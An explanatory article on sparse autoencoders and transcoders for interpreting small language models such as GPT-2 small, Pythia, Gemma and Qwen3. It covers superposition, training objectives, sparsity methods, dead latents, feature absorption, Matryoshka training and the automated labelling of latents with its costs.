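# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on small language models: how they work, what they are used for and what they cost

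## Why a model's activations need decomposing, and what counts as a small model

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. A sparse autoencoder takes the long list of numbers at one point in the model's computation and rewrites it as a short list of active units, drawn from a much larger set. People can often name what these units respond to. For example, one is active on text in Arabic script and another on strings of DNA letters. A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of the computation, learning to predict the step's output from its input. Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its weights and internal states.

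Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes, but most of these numbers, taken one at a time, don't correspond to anything a person could describe.

### What passes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts each vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

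*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack of layers in terms that much later work has kept. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically producing four times as many numbers as the stream has, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. The simplest of the nonlinear functions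 is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, and n is its length. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, n is 768, so a 1,000-token text yields 1,000 vectors of 768 numbers at every layer. Researchers can also take activations from the neurons of an MLP sublayer, where n is usually larger.

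Almost all of this work consists of multiplying vectors by matrices, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The first matrix in an MLP sublayer of GPT-2 small has 768 × 3,072 entries, each of which takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so applying it to one token costs about 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4.7 million FLOPs. The same reasoning gives a common rule of thumb for a whole model, two FLOPs per parameter per token. (FLOPs measure an amount of work. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip.)

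### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron was the obvious unit to start with, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. That is some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with single neurons. There is no such reason for the coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would change what each coordinate means without changing the model's behavior.

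Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Knowing that it is active reveals little about the text, and even less about what the model will do next.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents a feature, meaning a property of the text such as "this is Korean", as a direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Under the hypothesis, a model can store more features than the space has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once.

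A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Five arrows of length 1 point out from the centre of a plane, 72 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. To store feature 1 at strength 1, the network stores the two coordinates of the tip of arrow 1. To recover the features, it projects that point onto each arrow. The result is 1 for arrow 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 for each of the two arrows on the far side. Only the result for arrow 1 should be nonzero. ReLU removes the negative values, and subtracting 0.31 beforehand removes the small positive ones, though this somewhat distorts what remains. Two numbers can therefore represent five features, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

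When features 1 and 3 are active together, their arrows largely cancel because they are 144 degrees apart. The projections are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, whose arrow lies between theirs. After the subtraction, only feature 2 remains, even though it is not active. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is independently active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs. That share falls to 8% if each is active on one input in ten, and to 0.1% if each is active on one in a hundred.

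In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on this kind of task, using artificial features of unequal importance. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from 80% of inputs), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. The changes between arrangements were abrupt and depended on the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because nothing filters out the interference.

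This trade-off is far better in real models, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, than in the plane. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Models are also under pressure to use these extra directions. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons (3,072 in each of 12 layers) communicate through a stream of 768 numbers.

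None of this proves that trained language models store features in superposition. The toy networks learned from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. In a toy network, one can calculate how many dimensions each feature gets: one if it has a dimension to itself, half if it shares a dimension with an opposite feature, and two fifths if it is one of five features arranged in a pentagon. That calculation requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) argues for a measure that doesn't need one.

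A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. Partly for this reason, the group stopped trying to build models free of superposition and instead looked for feature directions in ordinary trained models.

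### Dictionary learning comes to language models

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it may be possible to recover the set from a large enough sample of activations. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and researchers had applied versions of it to word vectors and transformers before 2023. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder to tackle it on a one-layer transformer. Two papers in autumn 2023 turned the idea into a research programme.

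The dictionary is the set of learned directions and, by extension, the trained network that holds them. Each learned unit is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but it helps to distinguish a latent, which the training procedure produces, from a feature, which the model is thought to represent. The width M is the number of latents, and the expansion factor c is M divided by n. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce each activation while keeping few latents active.

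In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M (n = 512) and Pythia-410M (n = 1,024), two open models from the research group EleutherAI. To judge thousands of latents, they used a method from OpenAI researchers. A language model writes a description of a latent based on passages where the latent is active, then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. On average, their latents scored higher than single coordinates of the stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard statistical methods.

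The advantage shrank with depth. The latents scored about the same as ICA by layer 4 and showed minimal improvement in the final layer. Scores also varied a lot between individual latents. The first five in one dictionary for layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues suspected the scoring method was partly at fault, because latents in late layers are often easier to understand from their effect on the output, which the scoring model was not given.

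Their other test measured how the latents affect the model's predictions, without relying on descriptions. In sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with the other name, Bob. The researchers changed a name, recorded the latents' values at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, and copied those values one latent at a time into a run on the original sentence. Moving the prediction towards the new name took fewer edits with latents than with PCA directions. This is better evidence than the scores were that the latents capture something the model uses, though it concerns one narrow task.

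Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a far simpler model, a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations from those neurons, with widths from 512 (c = 1) to 131,072 (c = 256), and examined the dictionary with 4,096 latents most closely. One author rated latents and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. He judged samples from the whole range of activity, because many neurons look interpretable if one checks only their strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form even a hypothesis.

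One example is the latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron did the same job. The researchers searched the top twenty examples for each neuron and found only one Arabic example in total.

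Two controls help show whether such latents describe the model or only the text. When the group randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result, most of the latents they could interpret responded to a single token. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the typical latent had a fairly close counterpart in that model, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

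It is harder to say how much of the model the dictionary captured. Replacing the neurons' activity with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP sublayer provides, and the widest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages overstate how well the method works, because the baseline is a model with its MLP sublayer deleted. They also found no natural size for the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while one of 4,096 had three and one of 16,384 had many more. This effect, which they called feature splitting, leaves open whether a model has a definite number of features.

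Both papers are now dated, because later work has changed the training recipe and the tests. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to their own large models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

### The small models

"Small" has no agreed meaning for language models, and the upper limit has risen over the years. Here it means models with up to about 3 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, their weights take up at most about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. Six models of this size recur in the research on dictionaries.

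| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Layers | n (residual stream) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | EleutherAI, 2023 | 70 million | 6 | 512 |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI, 2019 | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Google, 2025 | 270 million | 18 | 640 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google, 2025 | 1 billion | 26 | 1,152 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba, 2025 | 1.7 billion | 28 | 2,048 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google, 2024 | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 |

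The parameter counts include the embedding table, which can hold more parameters than the rest of the model in the smallest models. Gemma 3 270M has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so its table holds roughly 262,000 × 640 = 168 million parameters, leaving about 100 million for the 18 layers. The resources a dictionary needs depend more on n than on the parameter count, and by that measure Gemma 3 270M is smaller than GPT-2 small.

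Researchers began with small models partly to save money. Bricken and colleagues estimated that, for an MLP sublayer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 times as many features as neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and could cost more to train than the model under study. A smaller model also probably has fewer features, so a modest dictionary might cover them, and researchers can train many dictionaries and compare them. Bricken and colleagues could also train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more than its size called for, which they hoped would give cleaner representations.

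Their last reason applies only to a one-layer model, where the latents affect the logits almost linearly, so one can tell from the weights which tokens each latent makes more likely. The group conceded that this simplicity also makes the results less likely to hold in deeper models, and pointed to the work on Pythia for reassurance.

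## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, without labels or a list of features to look for. The two aims of training are accurate reconstruction and few active latents. These aims conflict because representing an activation with fewer latents makes it easier to interpret but harder to reconstruct.

### One training step

The researcher runs text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the activation of every token at one layer. Tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations, so the training program shuffles the stored activations before drawing a batch. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 4,096 activations to train dictionaries for many layers and sites of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang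 and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 20,480 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B. At that size, one pass over the study's 5 billion training tokens takes about 244,000 steps.

The typical length of activations can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so McDougall and colleagues divided them by a fixed number before training to bring their mean squared length to 1. The same training settings then work at every layer. A few activations are extremely long, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from Alibaba's Qwen team, leaves them out of training. In Qwen3-1.7B, these long activations come mostly from the first token of a sequence.

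The autoencoder then encodes each activation x, a vector of n numbers:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with M rows, one per latent, and b_enc holds one offset per latent. Multiplying x by a row measures how far x points in that row's direction. Adding each latent's offset to its product gives the M pre-activations. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and the result, f(x), holds the values of the latents for this token. In the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, M is 32,768, which is an expansion factor of 16, and at most 50 or 100 latents are nonzero on any token.

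The decoder turns these values back into an activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each of the M columns of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds b_dec, an offset that is the same for every token. The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂. Many versions add a sparsity penalty for using too many latents. The Adam optimiser then adjusts every entry of the two matrices and two offset vectors slightly to lower the loss, and the next batch begins. McDougall and colleagues also rescaled every decoder column to length 1 after each update, and gradually raised the weight of the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

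### A worked reconstruction

A dictionary of three latents in a plane shows why the choice of σ matters. The decoder directions are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and all offsets are zero. The activation is x = (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third direction.

The pre-activations are 1.2 for the first latent, 1.6 for the second, and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 for the third. All three are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The decoder adds 1.2 × (1, 0), 1.6 × (0, 1) and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (2.4, 3.2). This is twice x, because the first two latents together rebuild x and the third rebuilds it again.

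TopK, which keeps only the k largest values, solves the problem in this example. With k = 1, it keeps the third latent at 2.0, so the reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly x.

The encoder need not be the transpose of the decoder, so training could fix part of this problem under ReLU. For example, a first row of (1, −0.75) gives zero on this x. But without an offset, no row can make the third latent positive on its own direction and zero on the other two. The third direction is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so a row that gives zero or less on both of those also gives zero or less on the third.

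### Four ways of forcing sparsity

| Method | Latents that stay active | What sets the average number active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All with a positive pre-activation | The weight λ of the penalty, by trial |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | k, exactly |
| BatchTopK | The B × k largest in a batch of B tokens | k, on average |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | All above a learned threshold, one per latent | λ, by trial, or a target built into the penalty |

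The dictionaries of 2023 used the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values, as their sparsity penalty. Ordinary training can't directly penalise the L0 norm, the number of active latents, because it gives the optimiser no gradient. Lowering a latent from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, reduces the L1 norm but leaves the L0 norm unchanged.

Training can lower this penalty without making fewer latents active. Halving a latent's encoder row and offset while doubling its decoder column halves its penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by holding every decoder column at length 1, or by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its decoder column in the penalty.

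A second problem, shrinkage, remains. The penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also makes the active ones too small. If an activation contains one feature at strength a, and a latent points exactly along it, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's value. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2.0 gets a latent value of 1.8.

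*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) attributes a related problem to ReLU. Pre-activations are often slightly positive when the feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. A negative offset removes them but lowers the true values by the same amount. In the worked example, an offset of −1.6 on every latent sets the first two to zero and cuts the third from 2.0 to 0.4, so the reconstruction drops to (0.24, 0.32). Larger encoder weights could correct the value at one strength of the feature, but not at any other.

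TopK separates choosing which latents are active from estimating how active they are. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids L1 shrinkage, and the researcher sets the number of active latents in advance instead of searching for a suitable λ. At equal sparsity, it also reconstructed activations better than ReLU.

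The weakness of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, it keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch, whichever tokens they belong to. In the trained dictionaries, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries little information, used very few. Because this rule makes one token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, a fixed threshold estimated from many batches replaces it after training.

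JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold from the start. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. A threshold of 1.8 would also solve the worked example, since only the third latent exceeds it and keeps its full value of 2.0. The training loss can then include the true L0 count, as long as there is a way to learn the thresholds.

The threshold is hard to train because raising it slightly, say from 1.80 to 1.81, affects a token only if its pre-activation lies between those two numbers. Nearly every token is unaffected, so the computed slope is zero and the threshold would never move. However, the loss averaged over all possible tokens does change smoothly, because a small share of them lies in the gap. For each of those tokens, the latent switches off, the penalty falls by λ, and the reconstruction usually gets worse.

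Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of this average loss. To calculate it, take the average contribution to reconstruction of latent values right at the threshold, subtract λ, and multiply the result by the density of tokens there. They estimate the slope from the tokens in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold, and give the optimiser this estimate in place of the zero. Suppose λ is 0.01. If switching the latent off for tokens in the window would add 0.03 to the squared error on average, keeping it on gives a lower loss, so the threshold moves down. If switching it off would add only 0.004, the threshold moves up. A window that is too narrow contains few tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while one that is too wide includes tokens far from the threshold. A width of 0.001 worked well on activations normalised to a mean squared length of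 1.

McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target, so researchers can aim for a chosen sparsity with JumpReLU too. They also penalized individual latents that are active too often, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found such latents harder to interpret than the rest.

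None of the three newer methods is best in every test. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU did as well as TopK or slightly better at equal sparsity on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK gave closer reconstructions than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at two of them. The choice among the three matters less than the move away from L1, and both TopK and JumpReLU remain in use. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Qwen-Scope* has TopK dictionaries, while He and colleagues trained theirs with JumpReLU.

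### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents in a trained dictionary that are active on a token. A dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 uses about 0.5% of them per token, on average.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in activations survives the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always outputs μ scores 0. Some papers report 1 minus this score, the fraction of variance unexplained.

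Delta LM loss measures how much worse the language model predicts a text when x̂ replaces x at one layer and the later layers compute as usual. It is the rise in the model's average cross-entropy loss. A rise of 0.1 means that the model gives the actual next token about 10% less probability, taking the geometric mean. Explained variance can't replace this measure, because it counts equally large errors the same whether later layers rely on the directions of those errors or ignore them.

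Many papers convert delta LM loss into "loss recovered". Setting the activation to zero raises the loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. This scale makes a dictionary look better than it is, as Bricken and colleagues warned about their own percentages. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

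He et al. measured the tradeoff between fidelity and sparsity on Qwen3-1.7B by training dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had little effect on explained variance but generally lowered delta LM loss. This would happen if the additional latents captured parts of the activation that vary little but matter for prediction. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall et al. found that a higher L0 and a wider dictionary both improved fidelity, and that neither significantly affected how well an automated test could describe the latents.

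The gains from a higher L0 can be small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for two BatchTopK dictionaries on the larger Qwen3-8B, each trained on 5 million tokens. The dictionary with an L0 of 86 recovered 98.4% of the loss, and the one with an L0 of 170 recovered 98.7%. High scores are easy to get on this scale, so the difference may be larger than it looks, but the second dictionary also leaves a reader about twice as many latents to examine per token.

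Reconstruction quality depends heavily on where in the model a dictionary sits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and found that the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. The prompts came from a few specific tasks rather than the general text used in training, which may have made these figures worse. In Qwen3-1.7B, the difficult layers came earlier. He et al. found that reconstructions preserved the model's performance best in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and progressively better after that.

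Within a layer, delta LM loss was highest for the residual stream in the Gemma 3 suite, but for attention outputs in the Qwen3-1.7B suite. The Gemma result is less surprising, because an error in the residual stream affects the whole input to later layers, while an error in one sublayer's output affects only a single contribution to that stream. The teams also recorded attention outputs at different points, before the sublayer's last matrix in Gemma and after it in Qwen, so the numbers for attention outputs aren't directly comparable.

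### Dead latents

Training doesn't correct a latent that is never active, because its value is zero on every token and small changes to its encoder row or decoder column don't alter the reconstruction. The latent still takes compute to train and memory to store, with no benefit. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for the last 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their dictionaries died.

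Two countermeasures brought the share of dead latents down to 7% in their largest dictionary. The first is to initialise each encoder row as a copy of its decoder column, so that from the first step a latent tends to be active on the inputs it can help to rebuild. The rows and columns can diverge afterwards. The second is an auxiliary loss. After the usual reconstruction, a second one approximates the error x − x̂ using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the highest pre-activations. The squared distance between the error and this second reconstruction is added to the total loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This trains the dead latents to rebuild what the active ones miss. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same loss and weight, and almost all of its dictionaries finished training with a negligible number of dead latents.

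Other training runs on similar models have gone much worse. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 77.4% of latents were dead in a standard BatchTopK dictionary for Qwen3-8B, and 89.4% in one three times as wide. The wider dictionary therefore had only about 1.4 times as many working latents (3 × 10.6% against 22.6%). Reconstruction scores reveal little of this waste. The paper's own variant, which compares directions by angle and ignores length, reconstructed activations no better than the standard dictionary, but it scored 0.81 against the standard dictionary's 0.67 at classifying texts with the single best latent.

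Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to prevent dead latents without an additional loss. If there are no offsets, a single latent with direction d can perfectly reconstruct an activation along d only if its encoder row multiplied by d equals 1. All three latents in the worked example meet this condition. In ordinary dictionaries, this product is close to 1 for many latents but near zero for a substantial group, and the latents in that group are mostly uninterpretable. Brzozowski and Chung build the encoder so that the product is always 1. Standard ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 latents had about 20% dead latents, and the constraint cut this to nearly none on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They have not tested it on larger models.

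### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues saw in their base64 latents, is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect an initial L in either case can use the two latents together. Splitting is a more serious problem when many narrow latents replace a general one. For example, a dictionary may have latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model may use the general category.

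Absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that looks like a detector for tokens starting with "s". It is active on most of them but stays at zero on "short". A different latent, specific to the word "short", is active there instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by setting the "short" latent to zero, which damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, setting it to zero no longer caused this damage.

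The sparsity objective itself rewards this arrangement, as a toy experiment in the same paper shows. The broad feature, the parent, is present on 25% of inputs. The narrow one, the child, is present on 5%, and only ever together with the parent. A dictionary with a separate latent for each uses 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input on average. If the child's latent instead points along the sum of both directions, and the parent's latent switches off whenever the child is present, the reconstruction is still perfect but the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An L1 penalty also falls. If the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the penalty on inputs with the child drops from 1 + 1 = 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder recovered each feature correctly when Chanin and colleagues made the features independent, but when they introduced the hierarchy, it learned the arrangement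 in which the parent's latent switches off.

They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested. A latent's description can therefore fit every example a researcher looks at and still be wrong about the cases where the latent does not activate. Someone using the latent to detect dishonest or biased text would miss those cases without knowing it.

More training may make this worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* includes BatchTopK dictionaries for Qwen3-8B that share a width and have nearly the same L0, between 85 and 88, but that saw different amounts of data:

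| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Absorption (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 98.4% | 0.026 |
| 25 million | 98.6% | 0.049 |
| 50 million | 98.6% | 0.056 |
| 500 million | 98.9% | 0.120 |

Training on a hundred times as much data raised the share of loss recovered by only half a percentage point, while absorption more than quadrupled. The toy calculation suggests that absorption rose because, once the reconstruction is good, giving narrow latents a share of the broad directions is one of the few ways left to reduce the number of active latents.

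### Matryoshka training

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) change the objective so that absorption no longer lowers the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several nested groups, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all of them, to reconstruct the activation independently. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of these reconstructions. The group sizes can stay fixed or vary at random from batch to batch.

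In the toy example, suppose the first group contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When an input has both features and the parent latent is active, the first group misses only the child's direction, for a squared error of 1. If the parent latent is off, the group misses both directions and the error is 2. Absorption still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now adds 1 to the first group's loss. Early latents therefore tend to represent broad features without gaps, and later ones add detail.

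Bussmann and colleagues found that, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, they found that Matryoshka dictionaries with an L0 of 40 showed much less absorption than ordinary ones but explained slightly less variance. The Matryoshka dictionaries were also better for detecting or erasing a specific concept. As width increased, their performance mostly held steady or improved, while that of other designs often fell.

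*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. McDougall and colleagues used the method for their own dictionaries but still list it as an open question whether it resolves feature splitting.

### Choosing L0

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation well but misidentify the features in it. In the earlier example of three latents in the plane, if the model stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), and both are present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). The pre-activations are 1, 1 and 1.4, so TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third latent and reconstructs (0.84, 1.12). The squared error is 0.04, only 2% of the squared length of x, but the active latent matches neither feature. The pressure to use few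 latents can also create such a latent during training. If red things and triangles often appear together, a "red triangle" latent can represent both with one active latent instead of two.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) claims that an incorrect L0 generally leads to incorrect features. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, the latents for first letters in dictionaries with a low L0 were rarely active on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. With a high L0, they missed fewer of the right tokens but were active on more of the wrong ones. The best balance came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, since the results also varied by letter.

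Explained variance and delta LM loss usually improve as L0 rises, so they can't be used on their own to decide which L0 to choose. Even at a fixed L0, it isn't safe to prefer the dictionary with the best reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a direction for each possible input, but would reveal no structure. McDougall and colleagues leave the choice of L0 partly to the user by releasing dictionaries with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 for four layers of each Gemma 3 model.

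## Labelling the latents and testing whether they reflect the model

Training does not label the latents, so someone has to find out what each one responds to. Even a narrow dictionary for a small model may have 16,000 latents, too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write and check the labels. A good label is weaker evidence about the model than it appears to be, because latents trained on a network with random weights can get good labels too.

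### From passages to a label

Most recent studies use some version of a procedure that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues released as open-source software with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The procedure first runs the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. Latents that are never active in this sample drop out. These made up 15% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

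For each remaining latent, a language model called the explainer reads 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked and their activation values listed. For one latent, the excerpts include "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer describes the latent as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

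The label depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. If it sees only the strongest activations, the label tends to be precise but misses many of the weaker ones. Excerpts from the whole range give broader labels, which are sometimes too vague to be useful. Testing a label only on strong activations doesn't reveal whether it misses weaker ones.

A second language model, the scorer, then tests the label by using it to predict where the latent is active. Cunningham and colleagues used an older method, simulation, in which the scorer predicts the latent's value on every token. Paulo and colleagues use two tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent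 is active on "the" only in legal documents, but its label is "the word 'the'". The label does well at fuzzing, since it picks out the right tokens, but badly at detection, since nearly every English passage contains the word. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the two newer tests match human ratings about as well as simulation does, or better.

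A label with a high score can still produce many false positives on ordinary text, because activating passages make up a much larger share of the tests than of ordinary text. If a scorer using a label correctly classifies 90% of activating passages and 90% of the others, the label scores 0.90 on a balanced test. But if the latent is active in only one of 1,000 ordinary passages, the scorer has a 90% chance of flagging that passage and also wrongly flags about 100 others.

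Free-text labels also vary in wording and precision. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with descriptions in a small structured language. These descriptions were as accurate as free text, but shorter and more consistent.

### What labelling costs

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million latents. They also give prices for scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each. Scaled to a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the costs are:

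| Step | Published price | Cost for 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing labels, Llama 3.1 70B | $200 per million | $3 |
| Detection, Llama 70B | $588 per 100,000 | $96 |
| Fuzzing, Llama 70B | $676 per 100,000 | $111 |
| Simulation in its cheaper form, Llama 70B | $3,600 per 100,000 | $590 |
| Detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5,500 per 100,000 | $901 |

Writing the labels and scoring them with both cheap tests therefore costs about $210. The $3 included for writing looks too low. The scoring prices work out to about $0.34 per million tokens, and at that rate the 40 excerpts alone (1,280 tokens per latent) would cost $440 per million latents. That is $7 for this dictionary, which hardly changes the total.

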